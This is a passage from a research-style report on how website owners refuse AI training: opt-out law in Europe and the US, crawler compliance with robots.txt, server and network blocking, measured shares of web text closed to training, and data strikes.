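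The Hamburg judgment offers some support for the other side. The image agency made the reservation in that case, and Grünecker's *AI and Copyright* explains that it could in principle benefit the photographer, Kneschke, although its form made it ineffective. A rightholder can therefore refuse through somebody else. But the agency was a licensee that Kneschke had engaged to exploit his pictures, whereas a hosting company usually only rents its customers an online shop. A court might treat the two alike if the platform's contract authorised it to reserve rights for its customers, or if customers knew about the default and kept it.

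Platforms can reduce the doubt if they accept somewhat lower coverage. Lawenda compares a default that the platform discloses to its customers with a question that each new customer must answer. The disclosed default reaches more sites, but an answer is better evidence of an informed choice. If courts reject silent defaults, a large share of Europe's refusals would lose their legal force at once. Developers that have promised to follow robots.txt would still have to do so, because their promise doesn't depend on who wrote the file.

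### Training and scraping in American courts

The United States has no equivalent of Article 4(3). American copyright law permits unlicensed copying that qualifies as fair use, which judges assess by weighing the purpose of the use, the nature of the work, the amount copied and the effect on the work's market. The owner's objection isn't one of these four factors. The Supreme Court held in 1994, in a case about a song parody, that a refusal of permission doesn't count against a use that is otherwise fair. A developer therefore needs permission only if training isn't fair use, whether or not the owner has opted out.

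At the end of 2025, no federal appeals court had decided whether training a generative model is fair use. The law rested on trial court rulings, which appeals may since have superseded. The two leading decisions, both from San Francisco and both about books, came within days of each other in June 2025.

In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, Judge William Alsup held that training Claude on books was fair use because it was highly transformative, meaning that its purpose was very different from that of the books. He also approved the company's scanning of printed books it had bought. But Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies to build a permanent library, which he held was not fair use. The company agreed to pay $1.5 billion, about $3,000 for each of roughly 500,000 works, and to destroy the pirated files. Alsup preliminarily approved the settlement in September 2025. The settlement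 didn't require Anthropic to withdraw any model, and because the case settled, no higher court reviewed his ruling on training.

Judge Vince Chhabria also ruled for the developer in *Kadrey v. Meta*, but on much narrower grounds. The thirteen authors lost because they offered no real evidence that Meta's models had harmed the market for their books. He thought that training without permission would often be illegal, because a model can flood the market with competing works. Alsup had rejected that argument, comparing it to a complaint that teaching schoolchildren to write well creates competitors. The ruling left open a claim that Meta had distributed pirated books while downloading them.

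In a third case, in February 2025, a Delaware judge rejected a fair-use defence by Ross Intelligence, which had copied material from the legal publisher Thomson Reuters to train a competing research tool. The tool wasn't generative, and Ross's appeal was still pending at the end of 2025. None of these cases depended on an opt-out signal. *Bartz* suggests that American judges may care more about how a developer got its copies than about whether the owner objected to training.

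Website owners have therefore looked for other laws that could give their refusals force. Ziff Davis, which publishes CNET and other sites, accused OpenAI of violating the Digital Millennium Copyright Act by ignoring its robots.txt. The Act prohibits circumventing a technical measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. In December 2025 Judge Sidney Stein dismissed that claim but left the publisher's main copyright claims in place. He reasoned that a measure controls access only if visitors need something such as a password or key to get through, which robots.txt does not require, and compared the file to a sign asking people to keep off the grass. The ruling leaves room for access blocks to qualify, so an American owner is in a stronger legal position with a real barrier than with a published request.

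Reddit has tried contract law because it can't easily sue for copyright infringement, since its users own what they post and give Reddit only a non-exclusive licence. In June 2025 it sued Anthropic in a California state court, alleging that the company's crawlers had breached Reddit's user agreement and burdened its servers. In October it sued the AI search company Perplexity and three data-scraping firms in New York, alleging that the firms had evaded Google's technical protections to collect Reddit posts from search results. No court had ruled on the substance of either case by the end of 2025.

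The contract claims face two obstacles. A company whose crawler never logs in may not have accepted any terms. Federal copyright law can also override state contract claims that amount to a private copyright, and Judge Alsup dismissed a claim by the social network X against the scraping company Bright Data on this ground in 2024. Reddit already licenses its posts to Google and OpenAI, so a victory would mainly improve its bargaining position when selling them to others.

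### The British requirement on Google

Britain now requires Google to let websites opt out of AI search features, as Search Engine Journal's *More News Sites Default To Blocking AI Crawlers* mentions. The rule comes from competition law. A 2024 act lets the Competition and Markets Authority impose conduct requirements on companies with entrenched market power, and the authority placed Google's search business in that category in October 2025.

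The British requirement is of little use to someone who wants to slow AI. It applies only to Google, not to OpenAI, Anthropic or Meta. Opting out of AI search features also doesn't keep a page out of Gemini's training, and the owner still needs to use Google-Extended for that.

### Opt-out and opt-in as legal defaults

The legal default determines whether developers may use text from owners who stay silent. Suppose that of 100 sites, five object to training, five welcome it and 90 never consider the question. Developers may use 95 of the sites under an opt-out rule, but only five under an opt-in rule.

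An opt-out rule also makes owners responsible for setting the signals and keeping them up to date, whereas an opt-in rule requires developers to find each rightholder and ask permission. Developers could not do this for millions of abandoned pages whose authors nobody can trace, so opt-in would exclude from training a great deal of text that no living person wants to withhold.

*Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in* (Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2026) calls the present arrangement "opt-in by default". The researchers argue that owners can't realistically opt out of every AI system, and that opting out achieves nothing once a model has learned from the work. All five work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns a large music catalogue, but the burden they describe falls hardest on people without a legal department. The publishers' coalition SPUR also objects to the present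 arrangement.

Default settings can strongly affect how many sites opt out of AI training. Lawenda found that on platforms that disallowed training unless the customer changed the setting, 60% to 95% of each platform's sites carried the opt-out, compared with at most 2.1% where customers had to switch it on. Differences between the platforms' customers may explain part of this gap, but it is probably too wide for them to explain all of it.

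A general opt-in law would probably keep far more text out of training than any campaign to persuade owners one by one. Ellen's demand for "free express consent" is in effect a demand for such a law. Developers would respond by seeking consent in bulk. A forum could write permission to train into its terms of use, so that its users agreed without noticing and the default favored developers again.

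An opt-in law also covers only training that takes place in the country that passed it. British copyright law has no data-mining exception for commercial training, so a company that trains a model in Britain on protected works generally needs permission. Getty Images sued Stability AI, the developer of Stable Diffusion, in London on that basis, but dropped the claim during the trial in 2025 because it couldn't show that the training had taken place in Britain.

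## Crawler compliance and technical blocking

A refusal that no court enforces still keeps text out of training if crawlers obey it. Researchers check whether crawlers obey by reading server logs, which record every request to a site, including the page requested and the user agent, the name the visiting program gives itself. If GPTBot's name appears next to a page that robots.txt closed to it, the crawler broke the rule. The method misses crawlers that hide their identity, so a log with no violations doesn't prove that a company took nothing.

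### Experiments on obedience

*Somesite I Used To Crawl* tested AI crawlers on two small websites whose robots.txt files refused all AI crawling. One file used a wildcard rule (`User-agent: *`), and the other named each AI crawler. The researchers linked to both sites from their own pages, and nine AI crawlers visited between September 2024 and March 2025. Seven obeyed robots.txt: two from OpenAI (GPTBot and a search crawler) and one each from Anthropic, Meta, Amazon, Apple and Common Crawl. Bytespider, which belongs to TikTok's parent company ByteDance, downloaded the file but crawled the pages anyway. ChatGPT-User, which fetches pages at a user's request, visited once and didn't read the file.

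The researchers also asked AI assistants to open the forbidden pages. The assistants built into ChatGPT and Meta's products obeyed robots.txt. The researchers tested 23 crawlers that outside companies run for the add-on apps in ChatGPT's store. Only one consistently read and obeyed the file, and 20 never requested it. Meta used the same crawler names for training and for users' requests, so a site owner couldn't refuse one use and allow the other.

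Kim and colleagues (2025) ran a larger test on their own institution's web logs. For 40 days they varied the rules in robots.txt and tracked how 130 self-declared bots and many anonymous ones responded. The bots were less likely to comply with stricter rules, which is the finding *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) cites. Some types of bot, including AI search crawlers, rarely checked robots.txt at all. A plausible reason for the lower compliance is that stricter rules deprive a crawler's operator of more material, since closing one folder leaves most of the site available while closing the whole site leaves nothing. If so, crawlers are least likely to obey a full-site block, the rule that somebody withholding text from AI would want to use.

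The two experiments are compatible. Kim and colleagues studied many types of bot from many operators, while six of the seven obedient crawlers in the other experiment belong to large companies with a reputation to protect. Both test sites banned AI crawlers from every page, so those seven obeyed the strictest possible rule, but the sites contained only basic text and images. Developers lose almost nothing by skipping such sites, so the experiment can't show whether they would also skip a newspaper's archive.

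In Lawenda's random sample of Slovak domains, sites that refuse Common Crawl's crawler made up 0.35% of those on the archive's recent lists and 2.75% of those missing from them. This difference is some evidence that the crawler obeys refusals. Its compliance probably matters more than that of any one company's crawler, because so many developers start from the archive.

In *The Odyssey of robots.txt Governance*, Cui, Zha and colleagues tested whether AI models had memorised text that robots.txt files told crawlers not to collect. Of 2,622 sentences tested, closed models had memorised 382 and open models 93. The researchers treat this as evidence that developers violated robots.txt, but the evidence is weak because a developer may have copied a page before its owner refused, or found the text in a repost or in Common Crawl. They also found 5,880 cases in which a robots.txt file gave conflicting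 instructions to a developer's own crawler and to Common Crawl's. If an owner blocks GPTBot but not Common Crawl's crawler, OpenAI can still get the text from Common Crawl.

Cui and colleagues have stronger evidence against ChatGPT-User, which fetched forbidden pages from a server they ran. OpenAI said in its documentation at the time that this crawler followed robots.txt. PPC Land reports that OpenAI now says the rules may not apply because a user starts the visit. Perplexity takes the same position on its equivalent crawler, while Anthropic says all three of its crawlers follow robots.txt.

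### TollBit's 30%

News reports often quote much worse figures from TollBit, which found that 3.3% of AI bots' requests violated robots.txt in the fourth quarter of 2024 and 13.26% in the second quarter of 2025. According to Digiday, the share had reached 30% by the fourth quarter of 2025, and ChatGPT had the highest rate at 42%.

TollBit sells blocking tools to publishers, so it has a commercial interest in alarming them. Its counts may still be accurate, but they include retrieval bots, which fetch pages to answer users' questions, so they don't measure what developers collect for training. TechRadar's *AI bot web traffic is closing in on human usage, experts warn* cites TollBit data in which training crawls fell by around 15% between the second and fourth quarters of 2025, while traffic from retrieval bots rose by around 33%. Suppose, with invented numbers, that retrieval bots made half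 of all requests and broke the rules in 60% of them. The overall violation rate would then be 30% even if every training crawler complied.

The share of bot requests that violate sites' refusals can also rise without any bot behaving worse. When a site adds a refusal, compliant crawlers stop fetching its pages, while noncompliant ones continue and their requests now count as violations. As more sites refuse, noncompliant bots therefore account for more of the remaining traffic. For a new bot, the count can instead understate noncompliance. PPC Land warns that a low count may show only that the bot is obscure, presumably because few sites have written a rule against it.

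On this evidence, most of the leading Western developers' declared training crawlers complied with robots.txt in researchers' tests. Retrieval bots and Bytespider had the worst compliance. This is fairly good news for someone who wants to slow AI, since training is the use that matters most. But compliance is voluntary, and OpenAI has already relaxed its position on one crawler.

### Blocks at the server and in the network

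An access block doesn't depend on the crawler's cooperation. The server checks each request's user agent and internet address against a list, and if they match an entry it returns an error instead of the page. Any program can send the user agent of GPTBot or an ordinary browser, so a rule based on user agents alone is easy to get around. Some AI companies publish the addresses their crawlers use, which lets a server tell the real crawler from an imitator but doesn't help it recognise a crawler disguised as a person's browser.

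*Somesite I Used To Crawl* found that 1,433 of the 10,000 most popular sites (14%) were already blocking Anthropic crawlers in 2024. The study visited each site with an ordinary browser's name and then with the names of two Anthropic crawlers. The 14% is a lower bound, because another 15% of sites blocked the testing tool whatever name it used. Only 35 of the 1,433 sites also named those crawlers in robots.txt, so counting refusals from robots.txt files misses most of these sites.

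Server rules can't replace control tokens such as Google-Extended, because blocking Googlebot or Apple's Applebot outright also costs the site its place in search.

Many owners of small sites can't set up server rules themselves, so they get whatever blocking their hosting platform provides. Among the platforms artists commonly use, Weebly blocked ClaudeBot and Bytespider by name, while ArtStation and Carbonmade gave all automated visitors a captcha-like test.

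Cloudflare made blocking much easier. Its network sits between a website and its visitors, so it can stop a request before it reaches the site's server. By late 2024, customers could switch on a feature called Block AI Bots with a single click. The researchers found that it stopped 17 AI user agents, but Cloudflare didn't publish the list, so an owner could easily have assumed it covered more. Of 1,875 popular sites on Cloudflare whose setting the researchers could determine, only 107 (5.7%) had switched it on.

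Since then Cloudflare has made blocking more prominent. In December 2024 it launched Robotcop, which turns a site's robots.txt rules into firewall rules that block crawlers that ignore them, according to PPC Land. Since July 2025 Cloudflare has also asked the owner of each new domain whether to block AI crawlers, according to Lawenda. The question reaches people who would never have looked for the setting, but not owners of existing sites, who hold most of the text already on the web.

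*Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that one large network now blocks AI agents by default on new domains' pages that carry advertisements. These agents browse on a user's behalf, so blocking them protects advertising income more than it restricts training.

### Logins

A login keeps out every crawler that has no account, including those the owner has never heard of. It can also strengthen the owner's legal position, because people who register usually accept the site's terms. But search engines can't read the pages either, which is a bigger problem for a blog whose readers arrive through search than for a subscription newspaper or a private forum.

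A login controls only who can fetch pages. The company that runs a forum can still sell its members' posts or train on them, and it may struggle to keep out software that members bring in themselves. *Get In, Decide, Prove* reports that in August 2026 a federal appeals court lifted a preliminary injunction that a retailer had won against a shopping agent operating inside its users' accounts. The dispute centred on the developer's decision not to have the agent identify itself.

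### Allowlists

An allowlist blocks every crawler the owner hasn't approved, so the owner doesn't have to track new ones. People Inc., a magazine publisher, switched to an allowlist at the start of 2026. In Digiday's *Reuters and Time adopt bot-blocking whitelists to rein in AI crawlers*, Lindsay Van Kirk, the company's senior vice-president of innovation, said the number of user agents it blocked rose from roughly 2,100 to more than 30,000. The old list had missed many user agents, but the increase doesn't measure how much scraping stopped. User agents are only names, so one operator can use many of them, and most of the 30,000 may have visited rarely or had nothing to do with AI.

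Reuters and Time made the same change in May 2026. Time now allows about 70 bots, including some that keep its website running. Reuters allows a bot if its operator pays for content, or if the bot sends readers to the site, helps it function or supports its advertising. The Reuters list includes some crawlers from Amazon, Google, Yahoo and Microsoft's Bing, as well as ChatGPT's user agent.

Reuters publishes its allowlist in robots.txt, so crawlers can still ignore it. The company combines the list with bot monitoring and enforcement on its servers. Its executives think publishing the list is still useful because it invites companies to ask for access and gives Reuters a public benchmark for identifying unauthorised scraping.

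An allowlist takes work to maintain, because useful programs are easy to forget. When People Inc. switched to one, it broke all its email syndication for about five minutes. Its partners' systems automatically check links before publishing, and the new rule blocked them. Reuters monitored bots for two years before deciding which ones it could block without losing revenue. Small sites rarely have staff for this. Blocking also saves money, though, and Reuters says that serving fewer bots saves almost enough to cover its blocking vendor's fee.

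### The argument for friction

None of these barriers stops a determined scraper. Some bots pose as human visitors, and some operators pay for networks that route their requests through household internet connections. Others buy the text from a company that has already scraped it. TollBit's *State of the Bots* (2026) devotes its first section to this trade. Van Kirk told Digiday that some of these companies don't disclose who they are and resell what they take. A frontier developer that buys from them can end up with text that publishers refused to let it crawl, even if its own crawler obeys every rule.

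Publishers reply that a barrier can be useful even if scrapers get past it. Van Kirk argues that blocking all bots adds two seconds to most scrapers' visits, and that having to pay for a household network cuts into a scraper's profit. If scraping becomes expensive enough, buying access starts to look cheaper. Alphonse Hardel, who leads content licensing at Reuters, says this has worked for the company before.

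The argument is sound for publishers who want to sell access, though the evidence comes mostly from executives with a stake in it. It is much weaker when the aim is to slow the training of frontier models. Suppose, using invented figures, that a developer wants a billion pages, each page takes two seconds longer to fetch, and evasion costs a tenth of a cent per page. Fetching the pages one at a time would take an extra 63 years, but with 10,000 requests running at once the added time is a little over two days. The developer would pay $1 million for evasion, less than a thousandth of what Anthropic agreed to pay in the *Bartz* settlement.

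A two-second delay does far more harm to a chatbot fetching a page for a waiting user than to a crawler collecting training data, so friction puts more pressure on retrieval than on training. It also burdens university groups and small companies more than the richest developers, who can afford both evasion and a licence. When friction works as publishers want, the developer buys a licence and still gets the text.

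For someone who wants to slow AI, access blocks are probably more useful as insurance than as an immediate limit on compliant crawlers. A crawler that already obeys robots.txt collects nothing from a site that disallows it, so a block doesn't reduce what it collects. But if the crawler's operator later stops obeying robots.txt, the block still gives the site some protection. Blocks also reduce what undisclosed scrapers can collect and resell, though nobody has measured by how much.

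### What blocking costs the site

Site owners risk losing readers if they block a crawler used for both AI training and search, or if they block every crawler because they can't tell them apart. If a company uses separate crawlers for the two purposes, as OpenAI and Anthropic do, owners can block only the one used for training. *terms.txt* (2026) reports that Cloudflare presents a small site's choice as one between allowing AI training and losing discoverability, which is too stark when the crawlers are separate.

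The loss of traffic isn't certain. Reuters told Digiday that its traffic had not declined so far, though its two years of preparation may make it unusual. Zhao and Berman (2025), in *Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI*, explain that the effect could go either way because AI can reduce demand for news sites but can also send them readers.

Sites that block AI crawlers may lose few readers. *terms.txt* cites a Pew Research Center study that recorded the browsing of 900 American adults in March 2025. They clicked on an ordinary search result in 8% of visits when Google displayed an AI summary and in 15% when it didn't. They clicked on a source cited in the summary in only 1% of the visits that had one. Pew doesn't claim that the summaries caused the difference. Blocking also doesn't always remove a site from AI answers. Some systems take titles and snippets from search results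 without fetching the page, PPC Land reports, citing the marketing company BuzzStream.

Search Engine Journal warns that smaller publishers who block crawlers can lose readers and get nothing in return, because they lack Reuters' bargaining power and AI companies may not offer them a deal. An owner who wants to slow AI wouldn't mind the lack of offers, and can keep the loss of readers small by blocking only training crawlers.

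## How much web text is closed to AI training

Published estimates of how much of the web refuses AI training range from under 1% to 79% because researchers counted different things. Lawenda counted ordinary websites in five countries, while Longpre, Mahari and colleagues (2024), in *Consent in Crisis*, counted tokens in three training corpora. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025), in *Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases*, examined the million most visited sites. The 79% figure covers only leading news sites and comes from Tobitt (2026), in *Eight in ten of world's biggest news websites now block AI training*.

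| Share that refuses | Share of what | What counts as a refusal | Date | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.70% to 3.82% | Listed sites in each of five countries | Any published signal against AI training | October 2026 | Lawenda |
| 5% to 7% | All tokens in three corpora | Robots.txt closes the whole site to at least one of seven organisations | April 2024 | Longpre and colleagues |
| 10.6% | The million most visited sites | Robots.txt closes the whole site to GPTBot | August–September 2025 | Bouchaud and Ramaciotti |
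| 20% to 33% | Tokens from the largest domains in three corpora | Robots.txt closes the whole site to at least one of seven organisations | April 2024 | Longpre and colleagues |
| 79% | Almost 100 leading British and American news sites | The site blocks at least one of six training crawlers | January 2026 | Tobitt |

Tokens are the most useful unit for judging a slowdown because developers train on text, not sites. A count of sites gives a newspaper with a million articles the same weight as a plumber's five-page site. The counts also differ in how complete a refusal must be to qualify. A news site that disallows only OpenAI's GPTBot is included in the 79%, even though it still allows every other crawler.

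### Tokens in three training corpora

Longpre and colleagues studied C4, RefinedWeb and Dolma, three corpora filtered from Common Crawl. They took the 2,000 domains with the most tokens in each corpus, about 3,950 distinct domains in total, and added 10,000 drawn at random from the 10.1 million domains that appear in all three. For these 14,000 or so domains, they retrieved monthly copies of robots.txt and the terms of service, from January 2016 to April 2024, from the Wayback Machine, an archive of past web pages. They classed a token as restricted if its domain's robots.txt closed the whole site to at least one of seven organisations: Google, OpenAI, Anthropic, Cohere, Meta and two archives, Common Crawl and the Internet Archive.

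About 1% of all tokens in the three corpora came from restricted domains in mid-2023, rising to 5% to 7% by April 2024. Among the largest domains, the share rose from under 3% to between 20% and 33% within a year. The rise began right after OpenAI and Google introduced GPTBot and Google-Extended, which gave site owners names to block in robots.txt. News publishers reacted most strongly. Among the largest domains, nearly 45% of news tokens came from restricted sites in 2024, up from 3% a year earlier. The researchers forecast that another 2 to 4 percentage points of all tokens would become restricted by April 2025.

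The audit by Longpre and colleagues gives several figures for the largest domains. All of them appear in both the preprint and the version published at NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference, and the two versions agree on the headline results. Three of the figures are shares of tokens: 28% or more for C4's largest domains, 25% or more as a summary of all three corpora, and 20% to 33% as the range across the three. The fourth, 26.5%, is the share of the 2,000 largest domains that have a restrictive robots.txt.

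The totals overstate what each developer stood to lose, because a token counted as restricted if the site shut out even one organisation. In 2024, sites whose robots.txt files shut out OpenAI held 25.9% of the tokens in C4's largest domains, compared with 13.3% for Anthropic, 9.8% for Google's AI training and 4.1% for Meta. Some site owners named the wrong crawler. On 4.5% of sites, robots.txt refused "anthropic-ai" or "Claude-Web", which Anthropic says it doesn't use, but not ClaudeBot.

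All three corpora also come from crawls that ended by June 2023, before OpenAI announced GPTBot. So the 5% to 7% is an estimate of the share of text a developer would have lost by crawling the same sites again in 2024 and obeying every refusal.

The audit found that terms of service restrict a much larger share of text. Sites whose terms ban crawling or AI use held 43% of the tokens in C4 and about 52% in each of the other two corpora. These estimates are imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 22% to 83% for RefinedWeb. Most crawlers don't follow such terms. Terms that specifically mention generative AI began to spread only in 2024.

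Lawenda looked only for terms that refuse text and data mining or AI training. He estimated that they appear on at most 0.092% of sites in any of his five countries, whereas 15.7% of the randomly chosen domains in the corpus audit had restrictive terms. The two samples differ in language and date, but most of the gap probably comes from general bans on scraping, which only the audit counted. The 15.7% figure is therefore not the share of text whose owners have refused AI training.

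### The largest domains and the long tail

A high refusal rate among big sites can go with a small loss of text. In the corpus audit, 26.5% of the 2,000 largest domains had a restrictive robots.txt, against 3.4% of the random sample. Suppose that the largest 2,000 domains hold 20% of all tokens. The 20% is an assumption for illustration, not a measurement. Suppose also that closed sites contain as much text on average as open ones of the same group. A developer that obeyed every refusal would then lose:

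20% × 26.5% + 80% × 3.4% = 5.3% + 2.7% = 8.0%

So about 8% of the tokens would be lost. The audit's estimates are lower, at 5.0% for C4, 5.6% for Dolma and 6.6% for RefinedWeb, which suggests that 20% is too high a share for the largest domains. In this simple model, they would have to hold between 7% and 14% of tokens to produce those results.

By the same calculation, if all of the 2,000 largest domains closed, the loss would rise from 8% to about 23%. To reach the same loss through the remaining domains, their refusal rate would have to rise from 3.4% to 22%. A campaign could write to 2,000 publishers, but it could hardly persuade a fifth of the owners of millions of small sites one at a time. A hosting platform, however, can change the setting for thousands of those sites at once.

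### Ordinary sites in five countries

Lawenda measured that long tail in October 2026 by crawling the Polish, Czech, Slovak, Hungarian and German domains that Common Crawl had recorded, of which 3,445,751 responded. He counted a site as opting out if its robots.txt blocked a named generative AI crawler from the whole site, if it published a signal against training such as TDMRep or Content Signals, or if it stated a refusal in words in a file such as ai.txt. Only 45,837 sites (1.33%) opted out, and the rate ranged from 0.70% in Germany to 3.82% in the Czech Republic.

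He left out sites that exclude all crawlers without mentioning AI use. Including them would raise the range to 1.19–4.03%. He also couldn't detect blocks on a server or in a network such as Cloudflare's, so the share of sites closed in practice is higher by an unknown amount.

Many of the refusals he found are narrow. Of the sites that refuse AI crawlers by name, 20% to 42% name only one company's crawlers, depending on the country. Between 47% and 82% don't refuse Common Crawl's crawler, which leaves their text open to any developer through Common Crawl's archive.

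Using lists of domains taken from Common Crawl can also understate opt-outs, because sites that refuse its crawler rarely appear in them. Lawenda measured this error in Slovakia, whose registry publishes all 493,505 registered domains. He drew 10,000 at random and could reach 7,787. Of these, 4.30% opted out, compared with 2.94% on the Common Crawl list, which had missed about a third of the refusals. No other registry in the study publishes its domains, so the error elsewhere is unknown, but the rates for all five countries are probably too low.

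This problem should affect the corpus audit less. Longpre and colleagues took their domains from corpora crawled before most site owners began to refuse crawling, so their list still included sites that refused later.

### How much depends on vendor defaults

On the Common Crawl lists, vendor defaults account for 78% of opt-outs in the Czech Republic and 71% in Slovakia, but only 15% to 20% in the other three countries. The legal status of these defaults is still unsettled.

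Sites are far more likely to refuse AI crawlers when their platform does so by default than when customers must turn the refusal on. IdoSell, a Polish company that hosts online shops, refuses AI crawlers unless the merchant changes the setting, and 95.2% of its shops carry the refusal. On Shoptet, the Czech shop platform, between 60% and 67% of shops do in the three countries where it has most of its shops. By contrast, Squarespace's setting against AI crawlers is off by default, and 0.19% of its live sites use it. Cloudflare adds AI refusals to a customer's robots.txt on request, and between 0.32% and 2.09% of the sites it serves use this option.

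Shoptet's default is also new. Lawenda examined archived copies of 25 of its shops and found that the refusal appeared on 23 of them between early or mid-August and the first half of September 2026. One software release therefore seems to have produced about three quarters of Czech and Slovak refusals. Without it, he calculates, the Czech rate would be 0.84% instead of 3.82%, and the Slovak rate 0.88% instead of 2.94%. Differences between platforms account for 84% to 90% of the gap between these two countries and Germany. A high national rate may depend more on which company hosts the shops than on public opinion of AI.

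Defaults account for only 30% of Slovak refusals in the registry sample, while files that appear on a single site account for 47%. The lists leave out sites that block Common Crawl's crawler. Few of those sites are Shoptet shops, because Shoptet's signal doesn't block any crawler. The 71% and 78% figures are therefore accurate for the lists but probably too high for the countries as a whole.

Changing a platform's default is by far the easiest way to increase the number of sites that refuse AI training, but it may do much less to increase the amount of useful text withheld. Shoptet's customers are online shops, whose pages presumably consist largely of product descriptions, often in the manufacturer's own words. The number of sites doesn't measure how much a developer would miss their text. A default is also easy to reverse. Shoptet refused on behalf of thousands of merchants in one release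 and can withdraw that refusal in the next.

### Popular sites and news sites

The estimated opt-out rate rises steeply with popularity, even within one country and under one definition. Germany has the lowest rate of the five countries, at 0.70% of listed sites, but 31.3% of the 131 German sites among the world's 10,000 most popular opt out. Lawenda found that across the five countries, sites on a popularity list opt out 3.6 to 13 times as often as unranked ones, and the gap persists when he accounts for platform and country.

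Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found the same pattern worldwide, with more popular sites more likely to block AI crawlers. They used data from Google's Chrome browser to identify the million most visited sites, which account for 95% of the pages that Chrome users load. Of these sites, 10.6% fully block GPTBot, and the share rises to 13.4% among the top 100,000 and 25.2% among the top thousand. Nearly as many of the million block Common Crawl's crawler (9.5%), ClaudeBot (9.1%) or Google-Extended (8.9%), so owners no longer single out OpenAI as much as they did in 2024. Googlebot is blocked by 4.0% of the sites, so some of the 10.6% may be blocking all crawlers, not just those used for AI.

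Blocking rates vary with a site's content as well as its popularity. Among the top million sites, more than 14% of news and entertainment sites block GPTBot, compared with 9.0% of education sites and 4.0% of shops. Shops are the largest category, which helps explain why blocking rates are so low in surveys of the whole web.

The 79% figure comes from news sites, the part of the web where refusal is most common. BuzzStream, a public relations software company, checked the 50 biggest news sites in Britain and the 50 biggest in the United States. Tobitt reports that 79% of them refused at least one of six training crawlers. A similar count in February 2024 found that 61 of 106 leading news sites (58%) blocked at least one AI crawler. The two counts may not have used the same sites or crawlers, so the increase is only approximate.

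Even among these publishers, the share that refuses any one developer can be much lower. Only 58% of the American sites and 29% of the British ones refuse Google-Extended. Some publishers also refuse every AI company except one that pays them. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti found that the *Wall Street Journal*, *The Times*, the *Washington Post*, *Bild* and *Le Monde* allowed OpenAI's crawlers under licensing agreements but blocked others. All five are classed as closed if a survey counts every site that blocks at least one AI crawler, although OpenAI can still collect their articles.

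### How refusals change what remains

Refusals remove some kinds of text much faster than others. News sites made up half of the 2,000 largest domains in the corpus audit but 5% of the random sample. Sites of organisations and individuals made up 71% of that sample. Longpre and colleagues expected a crawler that obeys robots.txt to collect less news and forum discussion and proportionally more text from organisations and shops. It would also collect older material, because the sites that refuse crawlers often publish every day.

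Reputable news sites refuse AI crawlers far more often than misinformation sites do. *Is Misinformation More Open?* (Steinacker-Olsztyn, Gosain and Dao, 2026) used ratings from the news-rating organisation Media Bias/Fact Check to compare 3,369 reputable sites with 710 misinformation sites, checking each site's robots.txt for the names of 63 AI crawlers. Among sites that had the file, 60.0% of the reputable ones fully refused at least one AI crawler, against 9.1% of the misinformation sites. The rate for reputable sites rose from 23% in September 2023 to 50% in January 2024 and nearly 60% by May 2025, while the rate for misinformation sites rose only from 4.6% to 9.2%. The two groups behave similarly only among roughly the 10,000 most popular sites, so popularity doesn't explain the whole gap.

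If a collection had 90 articles from reputable news sites and 10 from misinformation sites, and each site's refusal applied to every developer, a compliant crawler would keep 36 of the reputable articles and about nine of the others. The share of misinformation would double from 10% to 20%. This is close to a worst case, since many sites refuse only some crawlers, and developers filter what they collect.

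The gap also shrinks when measured by whether sites actually block crawlers. When Steinacker-Olsztyn and colleagues requested home pages under the name ClaudeBot, 24.8% of the reputable sites and 25.6% of the misinformation sites refused. Under another name associated with Anthropic, 18.0% and 10.2% refused. Many misinformation sites that don't refuse crawlers in robots.txt still block them at the server, perhaps through their hosting company, so comparing robots.txt files alone makes misinformation sites look more open than they are.

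#### Political bias in the remaining text

Bouchaud and Ramaciotti studied whether refusals also skew the remaining text politically. Among 3,668 news outlets rated by Media Bias/Fact Check, 58.0% of politically neutral outlets blocked GPTBot, compared with 19.6% of left-leaning and 4.1% of right-leaning ones. A crawler that obeys refusals would therefore lose most of the neutral outlets in this sample but very few of the right-leaning ones.

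They then tried a measure that doesn't depend on anyone's rating of the outlet. Earlier researchers had linked Twitter accounts to American voter records and scored websites by whether Democrats or Republicans shared them. Among the roughly 15,200 scored sites, 18.5% of those with a mixed audience blocked GPTBot, compared with 7.3% of those shared mostly by Democrats and 7.0% of those shared mostly by Republicans. The difference between left and right almost disappears here, so it may depend on how outlets are classified. The difference between the centre and the extremes appears in both tests, but it is recent. In September 2022, before ChatGPT, 2.6% of sites with mixed audiences and 3.0% of sites with one-sided audiences blocked Common Crawl's crawler.

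It is less clear whether this has already changed training data. In FineWeb, the share of tokens from sites with strongly one-sided audiences rose from 27.7% in 2020 to 31.0% in 2025. The researchers don't claim that refusals caused the rise, and partisan sites may simply have published more. In their discussion section, they also report much larger increases from before 2023 to after it, of 54.6% for the left and 43.5% for the right, so the size of the change is less well supported than its direction.

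The same study found that the remaining text had not become worse in general. It used FineWeb-Edu, the part of FineWeb that an automatic filter rates as educational. The share of FineWeb that passes this filter rose from an average of 8.3% before 2022 to 9.7% since then. Site owners are withdrawing educational text that developers value, but there was evidently enough elsewhere on the web to keep the average up. More than 20% of the sampled FineWeb-Edu tokens collected before 2024 came from sites that now refuse Common Crawl's crawler. Researchers who removed opted-out sites from FineWeb-Edu in a training experiment lost only about 8% of its tokens. The study's figure may be higher because it sampled only the million most visited sites, where refusals are common.

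Developers can also correct part of the skew. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti suggest adjusting how much of a corpus comes from each kind of site, so that the mixture resembles the web before the refusals. A developer can repeat the careful reporting it still has, but repetition won't supply the facts in articles it never collected. That loss would do little to slow AI. A model trained on fewer good news articles may be less reliable about politics and recent events but just as capable at programming or mathematics, and it could still be ready on the same date.

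## Data strikes, deletion and surviving copies

Most refusals come from owners acting alone or from a platform acting for them. In a data strike, many people refuse together to put pressure on a company. Vincent, Li and colleagues (2021), in *Data Leverage*, define it as withholding or deleting data to reduce what an organisation has available to train and run its technologies. They wrote before ChatGPT existed, and their aim was for the public to win concessions on matters such as privacy and the division of profits, not to slow AI.

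### Withholding, deleting and redirecting

Vincent and colleagues use the term "data leverage" for the power people have over a company because its technology depends on data they generate. The simplest way to use this power is to withhold future data, which people can do without anyone's permission. They can stop posting, visit a site less often, or keep using it with software that blocks tracking.

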